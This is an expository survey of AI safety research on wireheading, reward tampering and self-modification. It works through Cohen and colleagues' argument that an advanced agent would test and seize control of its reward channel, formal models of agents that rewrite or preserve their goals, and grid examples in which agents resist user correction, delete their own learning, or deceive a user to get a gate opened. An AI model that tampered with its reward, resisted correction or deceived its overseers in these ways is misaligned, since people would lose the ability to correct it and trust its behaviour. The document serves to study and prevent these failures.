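The constraint protects the agent's evidence about what people want, but doesn't stop the agent from collecting it in harmful ways. Even with working sensors, the cake agent may find out what people want by killing someone, because baking and killing are each worth 1/2 to it and it chooses between them arbitrarily.

### If the machine can edit the constraint

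Everitt and Hutter leave self-modification to a companion paper. In their slides, they argue only briefly, much as Hibbard did, that a rational agent will keep its beliefs and its utility function, with an exception for commitments made in advance. Whether this argument protects the constraint depends on how the machine judges changes to its own program.

Suppose the chess agent has an extra step before it plays, in which it can delete the constraint. Deletion doesn't touch the sensors, so B and C still agree immediately afterwards, and a constraint that checks only the next state allows it. The agent can then lose on purpose with its sensor fixed at 1. Without the constraint, V equals the expected received reward, which is 1 for this plan and 0 for honest play. An agent that plans with this unconstrained V would delete the constraint. Designers could require B and C to agree in every state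 that any later version of the machine might bring about. That would forbid the deletion only if the machine correctly predicts what its later versions will do.

The machine could also leave the constraint in place and edit its prior, the probabilities it starts with. If it makes itself certain that every state has a utility of 1, C predicts a reward of 1 everywhere, so fixing the sensor at 1 satisfies the constraint.

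A machine that judges everything by its present beliefs about the goal would have no reason to edit its prior in this way, but it might have no reason to learn either. *Value learners & wireheading* describes a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't yet know where. Its current utility function rates every place equally, so the drone sees no benefit in a plan that depends on finding out. To deliver the sandwich to the right place, it has to judge the plan by the utility function it will have later. The post argues that judging plans this way doesn't allow traditional wireheading, because the agent's utility function changes through an abstract calculation rather than a physical process. That is true of a fixed program, but a self-reprogramming machine can edit the code that does the calculation.

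Everitt and Hutter also make their agent judge actions by its future beliefs about the goal, partly because an agent that used its current beliefs might remove its own ability to learn. However, this choice leaves the constraint as the only protection against wireheading.

### Why a capable agent might test its own reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) raises a more basic objection to learning a goal from reward. When people send a reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that they are satisfied because the reward was sent, and no observation can refute this. Hutter is also an author of the original proposal.

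In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent can't tell from experience which one it should try to raise.

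In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen sets out six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out with a very strong bias towards the box hypothesis over the camera hypothesis.
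4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. If the agent has enough possible actions, some of them would probably let it gain control of its reward and keep people from interfering.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat weaker opponents, including people, if winning is possible.

The first four premises imply that the agent will run an experiment in which it puts a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward matches the number on the paper, so it rejects the box hypothesis and begins to maximise what the camera sees. The last two premises imply that this ends in catastrophe, because the agent can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people. An agent could wirehead even if those two premises were false.

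Testing the camera hypothesis can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks it is unlikely. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, 1,000 steps remain, and the test takes ten steps that earn nothing. If the hypothesis is right, the agent can then collect 1 at every remaining step. If not, it goes back to honest work. If the agent gives the hypothesis probability p, its expected total reward is 990p + 594(1 − p) with testing and 600 without, so testing is better once p exceeds about 1.5%. If only 20 steps remain, testing is worse even when the agent is certain the hypothesis is right, since it would collect 10 instead of 12.

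As with Demski's labelled examples, extra training doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If people cover the camera and press a button that means "this reward doesn't count", the agent can still conclude that reward is what the camera sees, except when someone has pressed the button. Cohen also discussed on Hear This Idea whether the agent might edit its own code to align itself with people. He thinks it wouldn't, because it would be discarding a hypothesis that its observations had given it no reason to reject, and might lose reward as a result.

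### Which premises critics reject

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI researcher Alex Turner disputes the assumption behind the first premise. He considers common training methods that adjust a network without giving it an explicit model for planning. He argues that because these methods only strengthen what earned reward in the past, the network need not have any hypotheses about reward.

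In a later post on his website, TurnTrout, Turner concedes that language models already understand the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about seeking it. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably prefers reward to completing its task. His main evidence is an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged the model Claude towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This counts against a strong general urge to tamper, but Turner notes that researchers can't yet reliably test whether a model chose an action for the sake of reward.

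Cohen replies that an agent that must learn new tasks as it goes has to treat some observations as evidence about its goal, and that it may be able to interfere with the physical channel that carries them. He also doubts that any system will maximise reward far better than people do unless it is trying to. His reply is fairly persuasive for agents that have to work out unfamiliar goals, but less so for a model that has simply acquired good habits in training. Turner's defence doesn't apply to value reinforcement learning, because the agent is designed to infer its goal from reward.

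Cohen accepts that the other premises can fail. The third fails for a chess program, because "I get reward for winning" is so much simpler than an explanation involving a computer on Earth that the program would never test the alternative. The second fails for a pessimistic agent Cohen has designed, which judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of its plausible models predicts. The fourth fails for an agent that values only the next few rewards, because a test would take up too much of that time. Even then, an agent that maximises reward over the next hour might break the clock so that the hour never ends. The fifth might fail for an agent in a secure enclosure, if it values only the reward it receives before anyone opens the door.

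### What the constraint does to the test

Everitt and Hutter's constraint can block the experiment with the paper, depending on what the agent knows. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 90% to the box hypothesis and 10% to the camera hypothesis, and considers holding up a card marked 1 while the box shows 0.4. Under C, the probability of a reward of 1 is 10%. If B accurately models how cameras work, the probability under B is close to 100%, and the constraint forbids the test because the two probabilities differ.

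But the agent might be as unsure about how its reward reaches it as about what the reward means. B then also assigns a probability of 0.1 to a reward of 1, and the constraint allows the test. The agent receives 1 and permanently discards the box hypothesis. This is the kind of uncertainty Cohen and colleagues consider, so the constraint gives the least protection to an agent that is still learning how its reward channel works.

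A stronger defence is to leave the camera hypothesis out of the candidates. In an appendix, Everitt and Hutter warn that a utility function that values received reward fits any reward the agent could get, whether or not the agent has tampered, so no evidence can eliminate it. They show that the agent has no incentive to tamper if every candidate depends only on the world outside the agent's sensors. In effect, this builds in the strong bias that the third premise rules out.

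Designers then have to distinguish the world from the sensors in the agent's internal representation, a step that value reinforcement learning was supposed to make unnecessary. Everitt and Hutter suggest utility functions that add up the values of many small parts of the state, so that the part describing the sensors counts for little. This might suit a goal such as making many people happy, but it suits chess badly because the board is also a small part of the world.

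*Controlling Arbitrarily Intelligent Systems* (Everitt, 2016) points out that an agent can learn to predict its received reward in any computable environment, but no agent can always learn both the true utility function and the delusion. Any record of actions and rewards fits many combinations of the two, so more experience won't settle which is correct. A cleaning robot that gets high rewards for tidy rooms might have working sensors and an owner who likes tidiness, or inverted sensors and an owner who hates it. Only the prior can favour one explanation over the other, so a machine that can rewrite its prior can also change which explanation it believes.

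## Judging the future by the utility function the agent has now: the theorems of 2016

A value reinforcement learner judges its plans by what it will later believe about its goal, so if it can edit itself, it may gain by deleting the constraint that prevents it from wireheading. An agent with present-utility evaluation judges every predicted future by the utility function it has now, even if it would have a different one by then. In 2016, Everitt and colleagues showed when this is enough to stop a machine from changing its own goal.

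### Why a rational agent would keep its goal

The informal argument is older than the theorems. Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, and he knows that he would kill them after taking the pill, so he refuses it, no matter how satisfied he would be as a murderer.

Steve Omohundro made the same argument about machines in 2008, using the example of a chess-playing robot. Suppose a robot whose goal is to win chess games considers a rewrite that would change its goal to winning at draughts. After the rewrite it would win fewer chess games, which is a worse outcome by the goal it has when it decides. Omohundro concluded that any sufficiently intelligent system would have a drive to preserve its goal, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it.

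The argument relies on Gandhi's ability to foresee what the pill will do to his behaviour and his ability to judge the result by the values he has before taking it. A machine has neither ability automatically, since it maximises whatever quantity its program computes. Everitt and colleagues therefore defined agents that lack one of these abilities and compared them with an agent that has both.

### Actions that also choose the next program

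In the model behind the 2016 theorems, every action has two parts. One is an ordinary act in the world, such as a chess move. The other picks either the policy that will choose the agent's next action or the utility function that will guide that choice. An agent leaves itself unchanged by picking its current policy or utility function again.

The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers. The agent can make almost any modification at any time and knows exactly what it is choosing. The only limit is technical. There are always more policies than names for them, so the agent can't choose some of them. Everitt and colleagues prove that designers can always add a name for an optimal policy, so this limit doesn't affect the results.

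Self-modification here means replacing the agent's policy, the rule that maps whole histories to actions. Since the policy covers everything the agent might do, the replacement could have a different world model, a different way of making decisions or no safeguards. Learning doesn't count as self-modification, because the policy already maps different histories to different actions. An agent that plays differently after a hundred games may still be following the policy it started with.

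Changing the utility function is nearly a special case of changing the policy. For any policy, there is a utility function that assigns the maximum value whenever the latest action is the one the policy would have chosen, so a machine can reach any behaviour by rewriting its utility function. The two kinds of change differ only for an agent that uses the new utility function to judge the results of adopting it.

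### Three ways to value a rewrite

Let h be the history so far, a the two-part action, and h′ the history after the world has responded. E is the average over the responses the agent expects, and γ is the discount. V(h′, π) is the value of letting policy π choose the actions from h′ onwards. The three agents value an action as follows:

- hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_next(h′) + γ V(h′, π_now)]
- ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ V(h′, π_now)]
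- realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ V(h′, π_next)]

The formulas differ only in their subscripts. The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have just after that step's action, while the other two use their present function for every step. The ignorant agent predicts its future actions from its present policy, even if it rewrites that policy, while the realistic agent predicts them from the new one.

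| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later actions to come from | Attitude to rewriting itself | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | either policy, with the same result | seeks it | comes to care only about survival |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent | damages itself |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it installs | avoids harmful changes | resists correction |

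According to Everitt and colleagues, designers who don't consider self-modification are likely to build one of the two faulty agents. Designers who treat the agent as separate from the world and unaffected by its own actions will typically get an ignorant one. An agent whose world model correctly describes self-modification can still be ignorant if the formula it maximises doesn't use that part of the model.

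*The Veto Variable* (2026) sums up the 2016 result as a single test: an agent can safely have the power to rewrite itself if and only if it judges the future by its current utility function. This test leaves out a condition, because the ignorant agent also uses its current utility function and may still wreck itself.

### The chess agent's decision

In Everitt and colleagues' chess example, the agent has found a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a constant score of x per step is worth 10x. If the agent keeps its original function, its play earns an average of 0.5 per step by that function. If it makes the replacement, every move scores the same under the new function, so it has no reason to play well, and its play would earn only 0.1 per step by the original one.

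The hedonistic agent makes the rewrite because it values honest play at 5 and the rewrite at 10, given that the new function will return 1 at every step.

The ignorant agent scores both options with the original function and assumes that it will play equally well either way. It therefore values both at 5, and its choice depends on how its program breaks ties. If it picks the rewrite, its play is actually worth 1.

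The realistic agent also uses the original function, but it foresees the careless play. It compares 1 with 5 and declines.

For the same reason, the realistic agent would keep its way of making decisions. Suppose it considers keeping its utility function but installing a hedonistic decision rule. The hedonistic successor would use the bug at its first opportunity. Even if the agent got one more honest step out of it, the plan would be worth only 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, far less than 5. A machine has no comparable reason to keep an encrypted reward function or a built-in revulsion. *Model-based Utility Functions* extends the conclusion to the discount, which such an agent would not change either.

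But the agent must have this protection from the start. A hedonistic agent has no reason to make itself realistic, since it already expects the highest value its formula allows. An ignorant agent would be as indifferent to becoming realistic as to any other rewrite of itself.

### The three theorems

Theorem 14 covers the hedonistic agent. It states that installing a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal policy, whatever the agent does in the world. The proof is short. Utility can't exceed 1 at any step, so no policy can be worth more than

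1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

and this policy reaches that limit. Foresight doesn't help. If the hedonistic agent correctly predicted how badly it would play afterwards, it would still value the rewrite at 10, because the new function gives bad play full marks too. Playing better only narrows the gap. An agent that earned 0.99 per step honestly would value honest play at 9.9 and still make the rewrite.

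Theorem 15 states that the ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in which successor they install after one particular history. This holds even if one successor is a program that burns out the agent's processor. The theorem assumes modification independence, which means that neither the world's responses nor the agent's utility depends on which rewrites the agent has made. For simplicity, it also assumes that the policies on offer ignore past rewrites. The agent therefore expects the same later actions, responses and scores in both cases, so the sums that give the two policies' values are equal term by term.

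*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small environment in which some ordinary learning programs make a similar mistake. An agent on its way to some gold can stop to drink whisky. The drink earns a little extra reward but makes the agent move mostly at random afterwards, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Some learning methods estimate how well the agent could do from each position if it acted perfectly from then on, even if it won't. Such a method counts the extra reward from the whisky but ignores the delay that the random moves will cause.

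Theorem 16 covers the realistic agent and also assumes modification independence. If the agent's initial policy is optimal by its initial utility function, u₁, then every later policy it installs will choose actions that are just as good by u₁ as those the initial policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction. The policy in force at the first step is optimal by assumption. Suppose the policy in force at some later step also chooses optimal actions, but installs a successor that would choose a suboptimal action after one of the world's possible responses. It could have taken the same action in the world and installed the initial policy instead. Doing so would have been at least as good after every response and strictly better after that one, so installing the successor was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The successor must therefore also choose optimal actions, and the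 same argument applies to the next step.

The argument assumes modification independence so that the initial policy is as valuable after a series of rewrites as before them. It also needs the agent to give every response some probability. Suppose a successor plays carelessly after one particular reply from the opponent, which has a 1% chance, and perfectly otherwise. Installing it lowers the expected value by 0.01 × 0.9 × (5 − 1), or 0.036, out of a total of about 5. An ideal agent would reject the successor for any loss, however small, but a machine whose estimates are off by a few per cent might not notice this one.

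The theorem covers only the histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. A chess agent that never opens with its queen's pawn might install a successor that plays terribly in the positions that follow that opening. This does no harm as long as the agent avoids those positions, but the guarantee no longer applies if somebody sets one up on the board.

Everitt and colleagues concede that part of the result is close to a tautology, because they measure an agent's performance by the utility it should really expect under u₁, which is exactly what the realistic agent maximises. The theorem's substantive claim is that the agent still performs well after any number of rewrites. Unlike Hibbard's Proposition 4, the theorem holds however the agent breaks ties.

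The theorem allows harmless rewrites, such as one that makes a routine faster without changing what the agent does. But an ideal agent has no use for them, since it has unlimited computing power and already chooses the best actions. The theorem doesn't cover machines with imperfect judgement, which are the ones that would benefit from improving themselves.

### What the agent has to know

The model assumes that the chess agent knows which new utility function its command would install. A real agent would see only a string of characters and would have to work out what the command does. If it guessed wrong, present-utility evaluation would protect it no better than it protects the ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues name this assumption as the next one to relax, and would like a theory of agents that learn what their modifications do.

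They also argue that their results carry over to less capable agents, which would have fewer opportunities to modify themselves. They are right about the opportunities, but a less capable agent is also worse at predicting what a rewrite will do, and the theorem depends on good predictions as much as on the right utility function.

The model also assumes that only the agent, and no one else, can rewrite its program. Orseau and Ring had already dropped this restriction in 2012, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, which treats the agent as part of its environment. At each step, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program runs. The agent can then make predictions about its own code, for example that engineers will give it new sensors or a more efficient program. Orseau and Ring note that neither the ideal agent AIXI nor the Gödel machine can make such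 predictions, even in principle. A realistic agent of the 2016 kind can't make them either, so it might take no precautions against other people changing its goal, even if it never changes the goal itself.

### When the world pays for a rewrite

Everitt and colleagues call modification independence mainly a technical assumption. They consider it reasonable if the agent's internals are secure enough that what it perceives can't depend on how it rewrites itself. The assumption fails if someone reads the agent's code and reacts to it.

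In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) let the environment read the agent's code but not change it. Read access is enough for the *Simpleton Gambit*, which offers the agent a large reward for making itself unable to act, because the environment only has to check whether the agent has done so.

Suppose somebody makes this offer to a realistic chess agent whose present utility is the reward it receives. The agent must replace itself with a simpleton, a program that repeats one act forever. In return it will receive a reward of 1 for ten steps and nothing after that. At a discount of 0.9, the payments are worth

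(1 − 0.9^10)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 6.5.

Honest play is worth 5, so the agent accepts. It has predicted the consequences correctly and judged them by its current utility function. Ten steps later, the simpleton is worth nothing and the old program would again be worth 5, but the simpleton can't change itself back. Theorem 16 excludes this outcome when modification independence holds.

The bribe has to be fairly generous. Utility can't exceed 1 per step in this model, so a single payment could never outweigh honest play worth 5. The offer also has to be credible. As the LessWrong entry on the gambit points out, an agent that accepts a bogus offer ends up with a very low payoff because it can no longer correct its mistake. If a bogus offer pays nothing, the chess agent should accept only if it is at least 77% sure the offer is genuine.

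An agent whose goal is about the world can still accept such offers. Suppose the chess agent's utility counts real victories, and an opponent promises to resign every game once the agent has installed a program that can't play. The agent would win more games that way, so it accepts. It has done well by its own utility function, but its designers probably wanted it to play chess.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No reward maximiser can therefore do as well as all others in every environment. An agent that could rewrite itself, and realised it was in such an environment, would have good reason to become almost any other agent. A harmless edit might be enough if the environment identified agents by their program text, but if it identified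 them by their behaviour, the agent would have to start behaving differently.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes environments that run a copy of the agent to find out what it would have done in other circumstances. One of them gives a reward of 1 if the agent would have taken the same action had all its past rewards been 0, and −1 if not. This amounts to rewarding the agent for ignoring rewards. An agent that learns from reward in the normal way gets −1 whenever the learning changes what it does. If it could rewrite itself, it would get more reward by removing its ability to learn from reward.

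Some ordinary dealings have the same structure as these contrived worlds. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, give the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, because other agents will then be more willing to deal with it. Suppose the agent earns 0.5 per step by working alone and 0.7 with a partner who has read its code and will sign a contract only if the agent cannot cheat. Changing its goals raises the agent's value from 5 to 7 by its present utility function, so a realistic agent makes the change.

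The dependence can also work in the designers' favour. If operators inspect a machine's code and switch the machine off when they find an altered goal, the machine has less reason to alter it. Modification independence is assumed so that a theorem can be proved, and breaking the assumption doesn't always make a change of goal more likely. But once the assumption fails, whether a machine keeps its goal depends on who can read its code and what they offer for a change.

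The other half of the assumption is that the agent's utility does not depend on its self-modifications. Orseau and Ring imagine an agent in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. Its utility is 1 as long as one pattern in its own code, its "heart", stays intact. This agent would refuse even a helpful rewrite if it disturbed the heart. Designers could build something similar by making the utility function penalize every self-modification. Everitt and colleagues consider this unnecessary, given Theorem 16, and potentially harmful, because a function that allowed only the useful rewrites might be hard to write.

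### Keeping the goal and wireheading anyway

Theorem 16 is about changes to the utility function or the policy. As Everitt and colleagues say in a footnote, it doesn't rule out the chess agent changing the chess program so that it reports high reward when the agent isn't winning. That would be input tampering, which would leave the utility function as the designers wrote it.

The chess agent's original utility function simply returns the latest reward. Suppose the agent finds a second bug, which makes the chess program report a reward of 1 at every step. Judged by the original function, its options are worth:

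- 5 for honest play
- 1 for replacing the utility function
- 10 for altering the chess program

A realistic agent declines the rewrite but still wireheads by altering the chess program. It does so even though it foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function, as the theorem requires.

The agent's commitment to its current utility function then makes the problem worse. Suppose the designers let it install a better utility function, one that counts real victories on the board. With that function, the agent would abandon the forged reward and go back to playing chess, which is worth 5 by its current utility function. It expects 10 from the forgery, so it rejects the new function.

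Two years before the theorems, Yampolskiy argued that wireheading in rational self-improving machines remained an unsolved problem, although many people believed that such machines would choose not to do it. The theorems support both views in part. Under their assumptions, a realistic machine won't wirehead by rewriting its goal, but they don't show that a machine whose goal is to receive reward won't wirehead. Yampolskiy gives counterfeiting as an example of wireheading in human life. Money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, and a counterfeiter produces the money without the goods or services. He can do this without changing his desire for money.

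Present-utility evaluation therefore needs a utility function that forged inputs can't satisfy, such as one of Hibbard's model-based functions. Realistic evaluation in turn gives the machine a reason to keep such a function. Everitt and colleagues say that protection against self-modification is little consolation if the original function is bad. A machine with a badly written function would defend it just as firmly, even against its designers.

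### Why a realistic agent might stop learning

An agent that protects its current goal may also resist improvements to it. Everitt and colleagues warn that if an agent learns about human values through changes to its utility function, a realistic agent will have an incentive to modify itself so that it doesn't learn.

Suppose a tidying machine has a utility function that gives 1 per step when the books are on the shelf and 0 when they are on the desk. Future utility is discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. The machine is programmed to watch the owner for one step and then switch to whichever function fits the owner's wishes. It assigns a 40% probability to the owner wanting the books on the desk. If it leaves the learning in place, it expects 1 for the first step and an average of 0.6 per step after that, because it may start putting books on the desk. The discounted total is 1 + 0.9 ×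 6, or 6.4. If it deletes the learning, the books stay on the shelf and the total is 10, so it deletes the learning.

The problem disappears if learning changes the machine's beliefs and leaves its utility function alone. Suppose the same machine has a single fixed function that scores 1 whenever the books are where the owner wants them. If it deletes the learning and always uses the shelf, it expects 0.6 per step, or 6 in total. If it watches the owner for one step first, it expects 0.6 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.6, so it has a strong reason to keep the learning.

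Dewey's agents can work in this second way. They have a pool of possible utility functions and assign each a probability based on what they have observed. The rule that turns observations into probabilities can be part of the fixed function, so the agent has no reason to stop applying it. But the designers have to decide in advance what will count as evidence about people's wishes, and if their rule accepts forged evidence, a realistic agent will keep that rule too.

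Exploration raises a similar difficulty. An agent that always takes the action it currently thinks best may never discover that its world model is wrong. Designers often force it to explore, for example by making it act at random now and then, or by having it pick one of its hypotheses at random and act for a while as if that one were true.

These detours usually look wasteful to the agent, given its present beliefs. Suppose a random move in the chess example is worth 0.1, and the agent makes one 5% of the time. Its average falls from 0.5 to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.48, so its total falls from 5 to 4.8. A realistic agent that can edit its program therefore has a reason to remove the random moves. Removing them does no harm if the agent's beliefs are right, but if they are wrong, the agent loses the part of its program most likely to reveal the mistake.

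Ring and Orseau describe how lasting such a mistake can be. Their survival agent, which cares only about keeping its original code, is in a world that responds to one action by deleting that code for a single step and then restoring it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it can't discover if the action becomes safe immediately afterwards, or even useful.

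## Using the current reward function while staying open to correction

A realistic agent won't wirehead by rewriting its goal, but it also won't let its designers fix a goal they got wrong. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues looked for designs that give an agent no reason to change its reward function or to stop people from changing it. One of their designs comes close, but only because the agent overlooks the effects of such changes, which makes the design unreliable for a machine that can rewrite itself.

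### Paths from actions to rewards

The analysis represents each design as a causal influence diagram, a chart of what can affect what. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards, and circles for everything else, such as the state of the world. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a decision marks something the agent knows when it decides.

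An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. A tidying robot may have a reason to charge its battery, because a charged battery leads to tidier rooms and so to more reward. If every path from the thing to a reward runs through the agent's later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence it is to get better information, as when the robot wipes its camera lens.

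A path shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward lies on such a path, but the agent would gain nothing by changing it.

### Rocks, diamonds and the standard agent

The running example is a small grid with one diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The agent moves objects by pushing them. Its reward at each step is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

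Each θ is either 1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by standing on a particular tile. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user corrects the function by setting θ_diamond to 1 and θ_rock to −1. The agent can therefore tamper by flipping the values itself or by walking around the user to avoid the correction.

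A standard agent maximises whatever reward it receives. It could earn at most 1 per step with the corrected function, for the diamond, and 2 with the faulty one, for the two rocks. It therefore flips θ_diamond, making both values 1, so that it can push everything into the goal area and earn 3. The user values this result at 1 − 2 = −1. In general, a standard agent may have a reason to tamper with its reward function, because the function lies on a path from its actions to its rewards (Claim 5).

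*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports an experiment with an earlier version of the grid, in which the agent can push around the words that spell out the reward rule. The rule starts out correct, but there are more rocks than diamonds. A standard agent quickly learned to change the rule and collect rocks. It earned more reward than an agent with the design described next but did much worse at collecting diamonds, so anyone who looked only at the reward would have chosen the wrong agent.

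### Two ways to use the current function

The remedy is current-reward-function optimisation, a form of present-utility evaluation that Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber. The agent can apply its reward function to any state it imagines. At each step, it uses its current reward function to score all the futures it predicts. It can't influence that function, because the function was in place before it acted.

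This can make the agent's later actions conflict with its earlier ones. It might spend ten steps pushing rocks into the goal area, receive a new reward function, and spend the next ten pushing them out. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency and distinguish two kinds of agent by how they deal with it.

A TI-considering agent takes it into account. It works backwards from the last step, calculating what each later version of itself would do with whatever function it had by then. In the grid, it begins with the faulty function and compares its options by that function:

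- If it avoids the user and delivers both rocks, it gets 2 per step.
- If it flips θ_diamond, its later self will deliver the diamond too, for 2 − 1, or 1.
- If it lets the user correct it, its later self will deliver only the diamond, for −1.

It therefore leaves the values alone, walks around the user and collects rocks. According to Claim 6, such an agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it.

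A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function will guide all its later actions. It expects to deliver the rocks and earn 2 per step whether or not anyone changes the function, so it neither avoids the user nor flips the values. If its route crosses the user's tile, it receives the correction and plans for diamonds from the next step on. According to Claim 7, this kind of agent has no reason to influence its reward function.

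Both claims assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it scores a state regardless of which function is in force at the time. Claim 6 also assumes that the function reveals nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

The TI-ignoring agent doesn't seek correction either. If its route to the rocks doesn't pass the user, it will collect rocks indefinitely. It can also make a later correction useless. Since it can push objects but not pull them, it might push the diamond into a corner to clear a path and be unable to retrieve it when the user asks for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues list this disregard for future goals as a drawback of both kinds of agent.

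### How well the agents match those of 2016

By their definitions, the TI-considering agent corresponds to the realistic agent, and the TI-ignoring agent corresponds to the ignorant agent. All four score the future with their present function. The TI-considering and realistic agents expect later actions to come from whatever program is then in place, and their main danger is that they resist correction. The TI-ignoring and ignorant agents assume that they will keep acting as they do now. Their main danger is that they are indifferent to changes and so accept even those that wreck them.

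The two settings match less closely in what the agent can change. The 2016 agents can replace their entire policy, whereas the grid agents can change only their reward function, not how they plan. Everitt and colleagues also assume that some working reward function always exists, so no rewrite can leave the agent without one. A TI-ignoring agent in the grid can't burn out its processor, so the worst danger for an ignorant agent never arises.

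The 2021 model is also broader because it lets the user change the reward function. The 2016 paper discussed resistance to correction only in a remark about realistic agents, outside its theorems, but the grid example shows an agent resisting correction.

A TI-ignoring agent also doesn't have to ignore every kind of change. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could consider changes to its reward function and ignore changes to its world model, or the reverse. By extension, designers might build a machine that ignores changes to its reward function but still predicts that a burnt-out processor would stop it from moving rocks. Such a machine would accept correction and still look after its hardware.

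This selective ignorance looks like the most promising version of the design, but the agent would overlook dangerous changes to its reward function. A change that made the function favour standing still, for example, would stop the agent as surely as a burnt-out processor would. Everitt and colleagues accept this trade-off. They say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

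### Would the open agent stay open?

Like an ignorant agent, a TI-ignoring agent that could rewrite its planner would be indifferent to becoming TI-considering. It would therefore have no reason either to keep or to give up its openness to correction.

A TI-considering agent would refuse the reverse change, because a TI-ignoring successor might walk across the user's tile and then deliver diamonds, which the agent's current reward function scores at −1. So an agent that is open to correction can stop being so at any time, and would then stay that way. If an open agent breaks ties at random and has a 1% chance of installing a TI-considering planner at each of 100 opportunities, the chance that it is still open at the end is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

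Hibbard's tie rule, under which an agent rewrites itself only for a strict improvement, would prevent this drift. The agent wouldn't delete the rule either, since deleting it isn't a strict improvement. But any side benefit would be enough to make the agent rewrite itself. If somebody offered to push one extra rock into the goal area in return for the rewrite, the agent would accept, because it believes its later behaviour will be the same.

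### When other people can read the reward function

Both claims fail if the reward function isn't private. As in the earlier contract example, an agent might change its function to win other people's cooperation. The diagram then has a path from the action to the reward function, to other people's behaviour, to the reward. This path bypasses the agent's later decisions, so an agent that ignores the effect on those decisions still has an incentive to change its function.

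Suppose the goal area has a gate, and the user opens it only for an agent whose stored function rewards diamonds and penalises rocks. Our agent has the faulty function and earns nothing while the gate is shut. If it is TI-ignoring, it flips both values, expecting to carry rocks through the open gate for 2 per step. But at the next step it prefers diamonds, so its attempt to deceive the user has turned it into the agent the user wanted. A TI-considering agent foresees this change and leaves the values alone, because by its current function flipping them would earn −1 and leaving them alone earns 0.

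That outcome is lucky, because a thief who opened gates only for agents that value rocks could corrupt a correctly functioning TI-ignoring agent in the same way. A private reward function is also hard to reconcile with good supervision, since reading a machine's code is one way to find out that it needs correcting.

### Learning a function the agent can't influence

Both kinds of agent described so far accept their current reward function as given. The alternative is uninfluenceable learning, in which the agent pursues a goal that its actions can reveal but not change. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions.

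In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the reward function the user intends and treats everything the user provides as evidence about it. According to Claim 8, the agent can have no reason to influence this evidence except to make it more informative. In the grid, an agent that knows the user is trustworthy visits the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal and collects them. The agent ignores a source it knows is untrustworthy.

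Unlike the TI-ignoring agent, such an agent has a reason to seek correction. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent with a settled goal generally has a reason to weaken human override, and likewise makes an exception for agents that are uncertain of their goal. But the exception covers only mistakes the agent can recognise. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an imagined agent that is meant to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction but is unsure how. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

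The design depends on a rule that gives the probability of each piece of evidence under each possible goal. The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this rule from experience, and the designers have to supply it. Suppose the agent starts out thinking the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds. Under a rule where the user's instructions are right 90% of the time, a request for diamonds raises the probability that the user wants diamonds from 50% to 90%. Under a rule where the user answers at random, the probability stays at 50% and the correction has no effect.

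Everitt and colleagues also warn against a shortcut in which the agent forms a best guess from the evidence so far and uses it to score the future, which makes it a TI-ignoring agent. To value learning properly, the agent has to account for what it would have learned by then in each future it imagines.

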